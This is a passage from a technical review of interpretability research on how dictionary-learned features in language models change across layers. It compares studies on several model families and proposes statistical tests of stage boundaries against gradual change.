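A belief about depth can also influence how researchers build their dictionaries. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small eight-layer model on 37 novels by women writers. Their dictionaries for layers 1 and 2 had 2,688 latents, those for layers 3 to 5 had 3,584, and those for layers 6 to 8 had 4,480. They reasoned that early layers capture words and syntax, while deeper layers contain more features and more abstract ones.

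Mahran and Simbeck then looked for latents that respond selectively to 11 themes, such as marriage, class and duty. The number of these latents rose from 4 at layer 1 to 147 at layer 7, with 142 at layer 8. They interpret the increase as a sign that later layers encode more features, which they had already assumed when choosing the dictionary sizes.

The larger dictionaries explain only a small part of the increase, since the rate of selective latents rose from 1.5 per thousand at layer 1 to 33 per thousand at layer 7. The threshold may matter more, because a latent at any layer needed an activation above 5.0 to count. The average squared error rose from 0.128 at layer 1 to 1.673 at layer 8, although the reconstruction's direction became more accurate. The activation vectors must therefore have grown, which would make it easier for latents in later layers to pass 5.0.

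The mean precision of the selective latents stayed between 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer. Repeating the measurement with dictionaries of equal size and a threshold scaled to each layer's activations would show how much of the increase comes from the model.

### The three statements in five model families

If the pattern comes from how language models generally work, it should appear in different model families. The table combines the layer-by-layer results from this and earlier sections. "Not checked" means that none of these studies compared layers to test that statement, though others may have.

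| Family | Early: latents depend on nearby tokens | Middle: shared meanings peak | Late: output describes latents best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Residual stream: supported. A few tokens were always enough at layer 5 of 12, but not at layer 10 | Not checked in GPT-2 itself. Similar models trained by Harrasse and colleagues showed a rise and fall, using cross-layer transcoders | MLP neurons only: partly supported. Prediction neurons became common from about the midpoint |
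| Pythia | Residual stream: supported. Heap and colleagues found that token entropy rose with depth | Not checked | MLP neurons only: partly supported. The pattern was similar to GPT-2's |
| Gemma 2 | Residual stream: mixed. Simple descriptions became less exact with depth, but isolated tokens remained a good guide | Residual stream: unclear. Single-language latents were present in the middle, but the studies did not count shared latents by layer | Residual stream: supported. Output scores rose in the last third |
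| Llama | Residual stream: supported with caveats. Coherent input lists almost vanished after the first third | Cross-layer transcoder: rise and fall. MLP output: clear fall, unclear rise | Residual stream: supported. Coherent output lists rose to over 50% at the last layer |
| Qwen | Not checked | One layer only, so no trend | Not checked |

Evidence from several families supports the early and late statements, but the studies used different measures and sites, so they aren't strict replications. The middle statement has the least support. Among these five families, a test found both the rise and the fall only in Llama, although Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed both. With Qwen-Scope, researchers could run the same three tests across the Qwen family.

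### Stages or a gradient

The best test of distinct stages is whether different properties change at the same layers. Several studies have used the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25.

| Property | Approximate layers where it changes |
|---|---|
| Directions of the densest latents (Sun and colleagues) | After 4, around 10, after 22 |
| Where active latents come from (Laptev and colleagues) | After 5, from 16, after 18 |
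| Matched latents with the same meaning (Balagansky and colleagues) | After 10 |
| Input and output scores (Arad and colleagues) | Around 13 and 17 |

There may be a real boundary around layers 4 and 5. Busigin and Pinter, using patching experiments without dictionaries, also found that four-fragment words reached the 80% mark at layer 5 in this model. But uneven sparsity might have produced the early boundary in Laptev and colleagues' results. The later changes are spread over much of the model, so they look more like a set of gradual changes than a single boundary between the middle and late layers.

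The dense latents are the strongest evidence against a uniform gradient. Their directions at layers 10 and 22 are similar, although the layers are 12 apart. Layers 4 and 10 are only six apart but belong to different groups. At least some signals therefore stay much the same across many layers and change faster at other depths.

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) reports a different result without dictionaries, using only whether each number in the residual stream is positive or negative. In four models from the Qwen, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, this method could detect 98% to 100% of 175 categories, such as animals and emotions, at every depth. After "the capital of France is", the closest tokens were words such as "capital" and "city" by 12% of the depth. They included London, Madrid and Paris by 38%, but Paris became dominant only near 75%.

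This supports a late change towards the answer but not a middle stage where concepts first appear. Nalagatla and colleagues could also detect nearly all of the categories from the embeddings alone, before the first layer. Their test shows only that words in a category have similar vectors, which requires less than recognising the same idea in different wordings.

Researchers could test the three-stage division against a smooth curve by fitting both to measurements from one set of dictionaries, then checking which better predicts the measurements from dictionaries trained with new seeds. For a fair comparison, the curve should have five coefficients, because the three-stage model has five parameters, one for the level of each stage and one for the position of each of the two boundaries. None of the layer-by-layer studies discussed here seems to have done this, though such a test may exist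 elsewhere.

Random networks could provide a further check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes applying an interpretability method to many randomised networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (number of random networks + 1)

Each network can be scored by how much better three stages fit the changes across its layers than a smooth curve does. If none of 99 random networks scores as high as the real model, p is 0.01, and the boundaries are unlikely to come from the architecture and the dictionary method alone. Finding the boundaries at the same layers for several properties would be stronger evidence that they separate stages.
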